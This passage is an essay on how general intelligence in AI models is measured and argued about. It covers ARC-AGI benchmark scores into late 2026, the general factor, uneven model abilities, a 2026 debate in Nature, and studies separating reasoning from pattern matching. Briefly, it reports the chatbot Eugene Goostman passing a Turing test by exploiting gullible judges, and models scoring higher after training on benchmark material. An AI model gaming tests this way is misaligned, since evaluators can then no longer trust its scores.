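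By then the leading general-purpose models also scored above 90%, but the foundation had stopped taking such scores at face value. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The private puzzles then differ only in detail from ones the model has practised on. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material. In Chollet's fraction, such training increases the experience in the denominator and reduces the difficulty in the numerator, so a score of 95% after it indicates less intelligence than 95% without it, though outsiders can't tell how much less.

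### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games on a 64-by-64 grid. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, and has to work out the rules and the aim by making moves. It therefore starts zero-shot and then learns in context. The 110 private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, to make practice on similar games less useful.

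The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful person needs *h* moves for a level and the model needs *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for unusually short solutions. Testers stop the model at five times the human number of moves, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that the model completed very few levels.

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models that spring, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The table shows, in percentages, how quickly scores changed. Its figures from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

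| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

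The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would score 100%. The human baseline for moves also comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, still used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to go on needing far more moves than people even once they could win, and it acknowledged that it was wrong.

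These results depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes each grid to the model and carries information from one move to the next. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote, and scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. A second harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, raised the score at that setting to 98.6%. With that harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one for no extra reasoning. Keeping earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The foundation believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. The second harness seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

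Astra cost much more than a person. Its best run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's definition also includes more than moves. The score leaves out what the model learned in training, including any practice on similar games, and how much computation went into each move. People bring a lifetime of experience to the games too, so it is not obvious how to make the comparison fair.

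*ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation does not think Astra meets this definition, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That is reasonable, but if a perfect score doesn't establish general intelligence, the scores below 1% in March were weak evidence that models lacked it. Astra's scores do show that a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few moves.

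### The general factor

As *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts, the psychologists' notion goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman explained test scores by a general factor and others specific to each test. In its simplest form the theory is:

$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j\,g_i+e_{ij}$$

Here *x* is person *i*'s score on test *j*, relative to the average, and *g* is that person's position on the general factor. The loading λ is how strongly the test reflects the factor, and *e* is everything else, such as a specific talent or luck. When scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.56, and the factor explains 64% of the differences between people on the first and 49% on the second.

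Researchers cannot identify the general factor from one model's scores, whether zero-shot, few-shot or with a chain of thought, because it only shows up across many test-takers. They have to give many models the same tests under the same conditions. Changing the prompt can alter the result, since writing out steps helps much more with arithmetic than with recalling a fact.

Several groups have looked for the factor in language models. In 2023, David Ilić found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the differences in performance in two large sets of results, one covering 1,232 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a general dimension in benchmark scores in late 2025. Epoch used the name "Claudiness" for a weaker second dimension that set apart Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at long tasks with software tools and relatively poor at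 mathematics and images.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but it is less clear that this reveals a general ability. Models differ enormously in size and amount of training, and more of both improves almost every score. If psychologists tested toddlers and adults together, one factor would also explain nearly all the differences, and it would mostly be age. Many models on public leaderboards are also slight variants of one another, so 1,232 of them are much less informative than 1,232 people.

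### Uneven performance

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI systems. Her observation seems to contradict the correlations above. Bubeck had already noticed this unevenness, now called "jagged intelligence", in GPT-4's mathematics.

Both findings can be true. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a test of spatial puzzles, and 70, 80 and 90 on a test of law. The correlation between the tests is perfect, yet every model scores 50 points lower on the puzzles. The general factor reflects the models' consistent order across tests, and jaggedness is the gap between each model's own scores. Benchmark totals can also hide unevenness, because a model that scores 90% may have failed questions that people find easier than the ones it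 got right.

Models with similar total scores on some tests can still score very differently on another. On ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 2.55% and 72.44%. Part of this gap may come from the harness, but someone who knew only the first two results would not have expected such a large difference. Ten models on the list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test can no longer separate the best ones.

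Mitchell also objects to giving models tests designed for people. Designers of IQ tests and bar exams assume, among other things, that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that performance on IQ puzzles may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but that nobody can assume the correlation holds for another kind of mind. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals, because they cannot assume those minds are like an adult human's either.

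However, a model with jagged abilities may still have general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find obvious. If general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, a system can have a great deal of it and still make bizarre mistakes. Human intelligence can look strange too, since our working memory is tiny and we are bad at abstract logic. An odd error shows that a model is unreliable at that kind of task, but only many errors across many kinds of task would show that its abilities are narrow.

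### A profile of human abilities

One response to uneven performance is to measure each ability separately. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. From the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities, they took ten components and gave each a weight of 10%:

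- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying on stored knowledge;
- working memory, the storage of long-term memories, and their retrieval;
- visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, which Bubeck considered one of GPT-4's most important gaps.

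Zero-shot success on examination questions provides scores for knowledge, reading and mathematics, but not for most of the profile. In-context learning is relevant to on-the-spot reasoning and working memory, but it cannot count as long-term storage because it lasts only as long as the prompt. Chains of thought can improve the scores for reasoning and mathematics, but they reduce speed somewhat.

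The weights are equal for convenience, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that any others would be just as arbitrary. A system could score 90% without being able to remember a new colleague's name the next day. The profile is more informative than the total because it shows which human ability is missing, but it gives little information about abilities that people lack.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

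In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the matter was settled and that current language models are generally intelligent. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal. Their preprint is titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, and Marcus's longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, appeared on his site.

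Chen and colleagues disagree with Marcus and his co-authors first about what general intelligence requires. Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who described their essay for their university, they look for breadth across fields and real depth within them. They do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of working or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. Marcus and his co-authors answer that this weakens the original idea, for which they cite Legg and Hutter, of robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones.

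That citation helps them less than they suppose. Legg and Hutter's measure is a matter of degree, with no threshold that language models could be shown to miss. It also measures only what an agent achieves, while the reply later criticises definitions that look only at behaviour. But Chen and colleagues' own definition has a problem too. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story noted that they define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric, although some human mental abilities involve controlling a body.

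The next disagreement is about evidence. Chen and colleagues propose three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
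3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that current models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Marcus and his co-authors reply that tests are easy to game. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges, and developers now train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them. This is a good objection to the first tier and to old benchmarks, but it is less persuasive about olympiads, which set new problems every year.

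Jaggedness is a more serious difficulty for the second tier. A person who earns an olympiad medal also has many ordinary abilities that a model may lack, which is the same problem Bubeck saw in GPT-4's mock job interviews. This is a reason other than prejudice to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person.

The two sides also disagree about which failings matter. Chen and colleagues argue that making up facts does not disqualify a model, because people have false memories and cognitive biases too. They compare a model that acts only when prompted with the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent without having its own goals. They also say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. Chollet's definition implies that the slower learner is less intelligent, because they needed more experience to gain the same skill. Whether the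 two equally skilled masters are equally intelligent therefore depends on which definition one already accepts.

Marcus and his co-authors say the models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, are brittle in new situations, and rely on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Some of these criticisms quickly became outdated. They dismissed the models' solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, and AI has since solved far more famous ones. The ARC-AGI-3 results also show models working out the aim of an unfamiliar game without help, though only in a small and tidy world. The economic evidence in their reply was never strong. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this depends on how firms adopt the technology as much as on what it can do.

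The remaining step is the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. This is an inference to the best explanation: general intelligence would explain the models' performance better than anything else.

Marcus and his co-authors object that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but few would credit them with flexible reasoning. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did, while relying on different criteria. The pigeon experiment shows that one skill can extend to new cases without general intelligence, but it leaves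 open what best explains a great many skills in one system. Chen and colleagues can accept that models use different criteria, since they never required models to work the way humans do internally. However, when the evidence in the news study was thin, people often withheld judgement while the models gave confident answers. This is a more serious problem for Chen and colleagues because it is a difference in behaviour, which matters under any definition of general intelligence.

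The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, put the objection in its most general form when he argued that a large enough table, listing a reply to every possible conversation, would pass any typed test with no intelligence. He also argued that an inference to the best explanation must use everything we know, including how the thing came about. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a shop, but not if we know somebody has been making convincing imitations.

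The imaginary table shows that behaviour can't define intelligence. But such a table would be larger than the visible universe, as Maudlin accepts, so it can't plausibly explain how any actual model works. Critics suspect that models rely on pattern matching, which is a more realistic alternative to general intelligence. Unlike the table, a system that relied on pattern matching would do worse as problems became less familiar, and researchers can test for that.

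## Reasoning and pattern matching: how to tell them apart

Maudlin's table is a version of a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981 to argue against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible typed conversation. The number of possible conversations of a limited length, such as an hour, is finite, so in principle a team of programmers could list every sensible one. Each time the judge typed a line, the machine would search the list for a conversation that began exactly as this one had, and print the next line. It would pass any test of up to an hour. Block thought it would still have only the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

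The machine only has to be logically possible to show that reasoning and mere retrieval can produce the same good replies. No real chatbot could work this way. If each word had just ten sensible continuations, a 100-word exchange could take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3 has fewer than 10¹² parameters, so it must compute most of its replies instead of retrieving them.

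There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, and a model could easily store all the answers. So it makes sense to ask how a model gets from what it has stored to a right answer for each kind of task.

### Four ways to answer a sum

A system could correctly answer 47 + 36 in at least four ways:

- With lookup, it has stored "47 + 36 = 83" and retrieves it. It can't answer a sum that it hasn't stored.
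- With interpolation, it has stored similar sums, such as 47 + 35 = 82 and 47 + 37 = 84, and picks a value between their answers. It becomes less reliable as the nearest stored sums get further away.
- With a collection of heuristics, it combines rough rules. A number in the forties plus one in the thirties comes to between 70 and 88, and numbers ending in 7 and 6 have a sum ending in 3, which leaves 73 and 83. A third rule, that the total is at least 80 if the final digits add up to ten or more, leaves only 83. The system fails where it has too few rules.
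- With a general procedure, it adds the digits from right to left and carries. This works for numbers of any length.

Critics who call a model a pattern matcher usually mean one of the first three. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other, which fits the fourth. The boundaries are not sharp, though. Anyone who adds by carrying relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, so even a general procedure includes some lookup. A large enough collection of heuristics will also get every ordinary sum right.

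The difference shows up in unusual cases. If a system is following a general procedure, four things should make little difference to its accuracy:

1. How common the answer is. Carrying leads to 83 whether or not 83 often appears in print, while stored answers and heuristics come from training text and are better where that text is plentiful.
2. Irrelevant content. The sum is the same for apples and electrons, but a system that responds to similarity may treat them as different problems.
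3. New combinations of known steps. A system that can add and can multiply should be able to do one after the other, even if it has never met the two together.
4. Length beyond the training cases. Carrying works for 30 digits as it does for three, but stored sums and rules about three-digit numbers are of little use there.

The predicted effects are small rather than zero because even a system that follows a correct procedure can make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A decline in accuracy with length is therefore not enough to show pattern matching. Researchers have examined combination and length mainly in step-by-step solutions. Altered tasks often test several of the predictions at once, though the first two predictions are easier to isolate.

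### Rare answers and rare tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and shifting each letter back by 13 recovers the message. The method is the same for every shift and every message. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, nevertheless predicted that language models would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, because their main training is to predict text. The prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

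$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well a possible message fits the coded text, and the second is how likely the message is as a piece of English. Only one message fits, so the second factor would not matter if the model estimated the fit perfectly. In practice, the model also gives some weight to wrong messages. Suppose it puts the fit of the right word at 0.9 and that of a similar wrong word at 0.05. If the wrong word is 100 times as likely in that sentence, its score is 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 0.9 for the right word, so the model chooses the wrong one. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake with a message about names that people had "chanted for security reasons", decoding "chanted" as "changed".

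McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks, usually with 100 examples per condition. Their likely sentences came from news articles. To make the unlikely ones, they replaced some words with less probable ones and then shuffled the altered sentences. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

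| Model and task | Likely answer or common version | Unlikely answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| GPT-4, reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
| GPT-4, swapping each article with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| GPT-4, translating into Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| o1-preview, decoding a shift cipher | 92 | 47 |

The first three rows and the last compare likely answers with unlikely ones. The Pig Latin row compares the most common version of this children's code with a rare one that differs only in its ending for words that begin with a vowel.

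Task frequency had an even larger effect on shift ciphers. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts and fewer than 3% with any other shift. The decoding procedure is as easy to apply to a shift of 12 as to a shift of 13, so GPT-4 was evidently not following it. When it failed, it tended to produce familiar text. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". Claude 3 did better and decoded some rare shifts well, though its accuracy also peaked at 13.

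These experiments required an immediate answer. When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its steps on the ciphers, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better with common shifts and likely messages. They claim only that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them, but that difference is enough to show that GPT-4 failed the first prediction.

The results for o1-preview were mixed. It did about as well on rare versions of the original tasks as on common ones, and formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. This removes much of the evidence that frequency mattered, but a difference might not show when scores are so high. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list much better into alphabetical order than into reverse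 order. When shift ciphers encoded unlikely messages, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

o1-preview also wrote longer hidden chains of thought before giving unlikely answers, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence of difficulty. The longer chains are weaker evidence of pattern matching than the accuracy scores. A careful person who decoded a message as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" would also suspect a mistake and check the work. But that person should still get the right answer, whereas o1-preview decoded unlikely messages correctly only about half as often as likely ones. The preview dates from September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of models in late 2026. Still, the follow-up shows that training for reasoning can greatly reduce the effect of frequency without removing it.

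### Irrelevant details

An ideal solver would also ignore details that have no bearing on the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, often does not. In 12 of 35 families of physics problems, irrelevant variables reduced the probability the model gave to the right answer by at least 39%, enough to lower a probability of 80% to less than 49%.

Concluding that such a model isn't reasoning assumes that people do better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption by giving 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems, each with two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on a table, someone called Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In others, the reader must identify the cause instead of the outcome, or say where a city or a painting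 is after Ali has turned around.

People got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but most of the other models had trouble with the same problems as people. Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.89 across the types of problem, although it got only 61% right. People and models both did better when the object Ali faced or turned away from was distant, such as Chicago, than when it was a painting in the same room, even though turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either.

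The largest effect came from changing one noun. When told that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer when "stew" replaced "coffee".

People often heat stew on a stove and seldom do this with coffee, so readers of the stew problem probably fill in the usual story and overlook the table. Readers also normally assume that a story mentions a stove for a reason, and Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. That assumption could make the stew question misleading, but it can't explain the difference between the two problems, because the coffee problem mentions the stove too. Readers seem to be responding to the problem's content and what it resembles, which critics find suspicious when language models do it.

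Carelessness doesn't explain the errors either. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again when it reappeared, and some wrote justifications for their mistaken answers.

### Would human reasoning pass?

Psychologists have known about such effects for decades. In the selection task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right. Many choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

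In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a problem with the same logical form. The students imagined they were police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19, and the cards showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. About three quarters correctly chose beer and 16, but nobody solved an abstract version in the same experiment. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found a related effect in 1983 when they asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

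People can know a rule and still misapply it. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier experiments by Lupyan in which people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones sometimes judged 798 to be odd. Many who got it right still said 798 was "less even" than 400.

Human reasoning therefore fails the second prediction, at least when people answer quickly and without help. If sensitivity to content proves that a model isn't reasoning, it proves the same of most people who have tried Wason's cards. Yet people can follow general procedures when they learn logic or work through a sum on paper, and someone who misjudges the direction of a painting can see the mistake when they think again. A wrong answer of this kind shows how a person or model reached it on that occasion, but finding out whether they can also reason requires giving them time and somewhere to write.

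The comparison with people is a weaker defence of the models on the first prediction. McCoy and colleagues did not test people. They note that people also process likely sentences more easily and do better at tasks they have practised, but they suspect that people are less affected because people can deliberately apply an abstract method. For example, most adults who can decode a shift of 13 by counting letters could surely decode a shift of 12, given enough patience.

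Besides defending the models against a double standard, Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching is how people and language models normally deal with everyday causes and effects, and that it suits such problems because the details usually matter. That is plausible for the people and for models like Gemma, but less convincing for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which avoided many of the human errors.

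### Evidence from inside the models

Block's point also applies to shared mistakes, because people and models could make them for different reasons. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore examined attention heads, the components that pass information from one part of a text to another, in open models. They wrote variants of each problem that changed either the relation, such as from "North of" to "South of", or an irrelevant detail, such as from a painting to a mountain. They then copied one head's activity from a variant into the model's run on the original problem and measured how far the model's answer shifted. They used these shifts to determine whether the head responded more to the relation or to the detail.

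Next they switched off the heads of each type, a few at a time. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same pattern held on average across 15 models, and also appeared in accuracy, though much more weakly.

The experiment is good evidence that Gemma's resemblance to people depends on content. It doesn't show that correct answers depend on content to the same degree, and it could miss a general procedure spread across many attention heads that each contribute a little. Studdiford and Lupyan found heads that tracked the abstract relations, so these models had some of the components of a general procedure, even if they made little use of them here. The study did not examine the internals of the highest-scoring models.

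Arithmetic shows a collection of heuristics at work more clearly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models that had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. To find the components that mattered, they replaced each component's activity with its activity on a different problem and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the units in each, were enough to get the answers right.

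Most of these units responded to a simple numerical pattern. For example, 226 − 68 activated a unit that responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and this unit made every number in that range slightly more likely. Other units responded to other features of the problem and favoured other sets of numbers. Their combined effect raised the likelihood of 158 the most, although no single unit picked it out. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important units as heuristics of this kind. They conclude that the models neither memorize individual sums nor use anything like the method children learn.

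This is strong evidence about answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes them out could still carry digits correctly, using heuristics only for the small sum at each step, much as a person uses memorised single-digit sums.

For factual questions, researchers have found something closer to a chain of inference. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas, then combined it with the request for a capital to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that the answer depended on the intermediate step. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, of the kind that simple association would produce.

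*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such "parallel mechanisms" as a sign that any understanding in language models is radically unlike ours. This may exaggerate the contrast, since a person who knows the rule for even numbers but hesitates over whether 798 is even also seems to be using both a rule and an association.

### Symbols inside a network

A general procedure has to keep track of which thing plays which part. Many cognitive scientists have thought that this requires symbols, discrete units that a system can put into any position in a structure. Neural networks represent words as lists of numbers, and if a network simply added up the lists for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether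 networks solve this problem with a formula that cognitive scientists proposed in 1990:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Each *f* is the list of numbers for a word, and each *r* is the list for its role, such as subject or object. ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid. *W* and *b* stretch and shift the sum of the grids into *E*, the form that the network uses. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (0, 3), adding them gives (2, 4) in either order. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the subject's numbers go into the first column of the grid and the object's into the second. The two sentences then have different grids, even though they contain the same words.

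The team fitted this formula to the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it worked on six kinds of task in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They then replaced the model's representation of each problem with the one from the formula. This reduced its accuracy on each kind of task by an average of at most 2.36 percentage points.

They could also edit one part of a problem. The correct answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. When they subtracted the formula's representation of the 3 and added its representation of an 8, the model should have answered −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they could make the model respond as though the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. In separate tests on lists and sentences, the formula could often predict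 how a network would represent a word in a position missing from the examples used to fit the formula. This suggests that networks combine words and roles systematically, as the third prediction requires.

However, McCoy and colleagues describe how the models store a problem, not how they work out the answer. They also found this structure in the sentence representations of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that was very poor at reasoning. So the structure makes a general procedure possible, but a model with this structure can still rely on heuristics.

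Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, come closer to describing a procedure. They studied how Llama 3 70B works out an abstract rule from examples. Suppose the prompt contains "dog cup dog" and then "pen sky", so the next word should be "pen". In the early layers, certain attention heads replace each word with a kind of variable, A or B, according to which words are the same. Heads in the middle layers continue the sequence of variables, predicting A after A and B. Heads in the later layers then retrieve the word that A stands for, "pen". The middle heads deal only with variables, so they can continue the pattern whatever the words are.

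### Two solutions with the same score

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used almost the same puzzle to find out when a network learns such a procedure and when it learns a shortcut instead. They trained small networks from scratch, so they controlled all the training data. Each problem followed the rule ABA or ABB. In some training sets, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then identify the rule from the last word of the example, without comparing it with the other two. If that word appeared only as B in training, the rule had to be ABB.

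Networks trained on such data were nearly perfect on new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A appeared as B. Networks with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed, even though their training data allowed the same shortcut.

Li and Webb also looked for the procedure directly. They replaced a network's internal marker for A with its marker for B and counted how often the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. With 100 words, it changed in 5% of cases when there were two rules to learn and in 95% when there were ten, so the more varied training had produced a network that relied on the variables. Some networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without variables, and developed a solution that used them when training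 continued long after they had mastered the task.

Shortcuts learned early can be harmful. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes models that learned to predict the final order of shuffled items. Those that relied on a heuristic early in training tended to generalise worse and had more trouble with long sequences.

These results give some support to Bubeck's hypothesis that varied data force a network to find general principles. His evidence was one comparison between two training sets, whereas Li and Webb varied the number of examples, words and rules separately and found that increasing each one helped. The effect didn't depend on the architecture of language models, since much simpler networks also learned to use variables. But their puzzle has three words and at most ten rules, and the variety of text on the web may not have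 the same effect on, say, legal argument.

The reversed test could distinguish between the two solutions only because Li and Webb knew which associations their networks had learned from. For a model like GPT-4, outsiders have to guess what was in the training data before they can design a test where familiarity with that data doesn't help.

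## Zero-shot success: was the task new to the model?

Bubeck's argument about GPT-4 began with the premise that the tasks were new to the model. Researchers often describe a model's success on a task as "zero-shot", which can sound like the same claim. But people have used the term in three ways:

- *No examples in the prompt.* The user supplies an instruction or a question, without any solved examples.
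- *No training on the task.* Nobody trained the model on examples of this kind of task.
- *Nothing similar in training.* The training data contained no examples of the task, no explanation of how to do it, and nothing that the model could easily adapt.

Most researchers now use "zero-shot" to mean only that the prompt has no examples, which anyone can check by reading it. A request to translate "cheese" into French meets this condition, although every large model was trained on a huge amount of text in both languages.

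### From zero-data learning to chatbots

The idea goes back to 2008, when Hugo Larochelle, Dumitru Erhan and Yoshua Bengio introduced "zero-data learning". Their programs had to handle categories for which they had only a description and no training data. In one experiment, a program had to recognise characters missing from its training set, using a small standard picture of each character as the description. Within a year other researchers were calling this zero-shot learning. These researchers chose the training data and deliberately left out the test categories, so "zero" meant that the program had trained on no examples of those categories.

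OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, used the term "zero-shot" for a model trained on about eight million web documents. To get a summary, the team added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, because people on internet forums write that ("too long; didn't read") before a summary. The team had tried to remove non-English pages but still found about 10 megabytes of French, and the paper printed several passages in which an English phrase appeared next to its French translation. OpenAI had not set out to teach GPT-2 to summarise or translate, but the training data contained examples of both. A year later, Brown and colleagues defined zero-shot for GPT-3 by the prompt alone.

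Instruction training made it even less likely that a task given zero-shot was new to the model. In 2021 researchers at Google tried to keep the test tasks new when they trained a model called FLAN on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. Before testing FLAN on one type of task, such as translation, they removed every dataset of that type from its instruction training. FLAN still beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. This is good evidence that practice in following instructions carries over to other types of task, though the pretraining text could still have included examples of the type they removed.

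A company that makes a chatbot has no reason to hold tasks back from training in this way. It wants the model to do well at whatever people ask, so it trains on as many kinds of request as possible, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. When a chatbot summarises a report without any examples in the prompt, it has probably been trained on thousands of examples of summaries.

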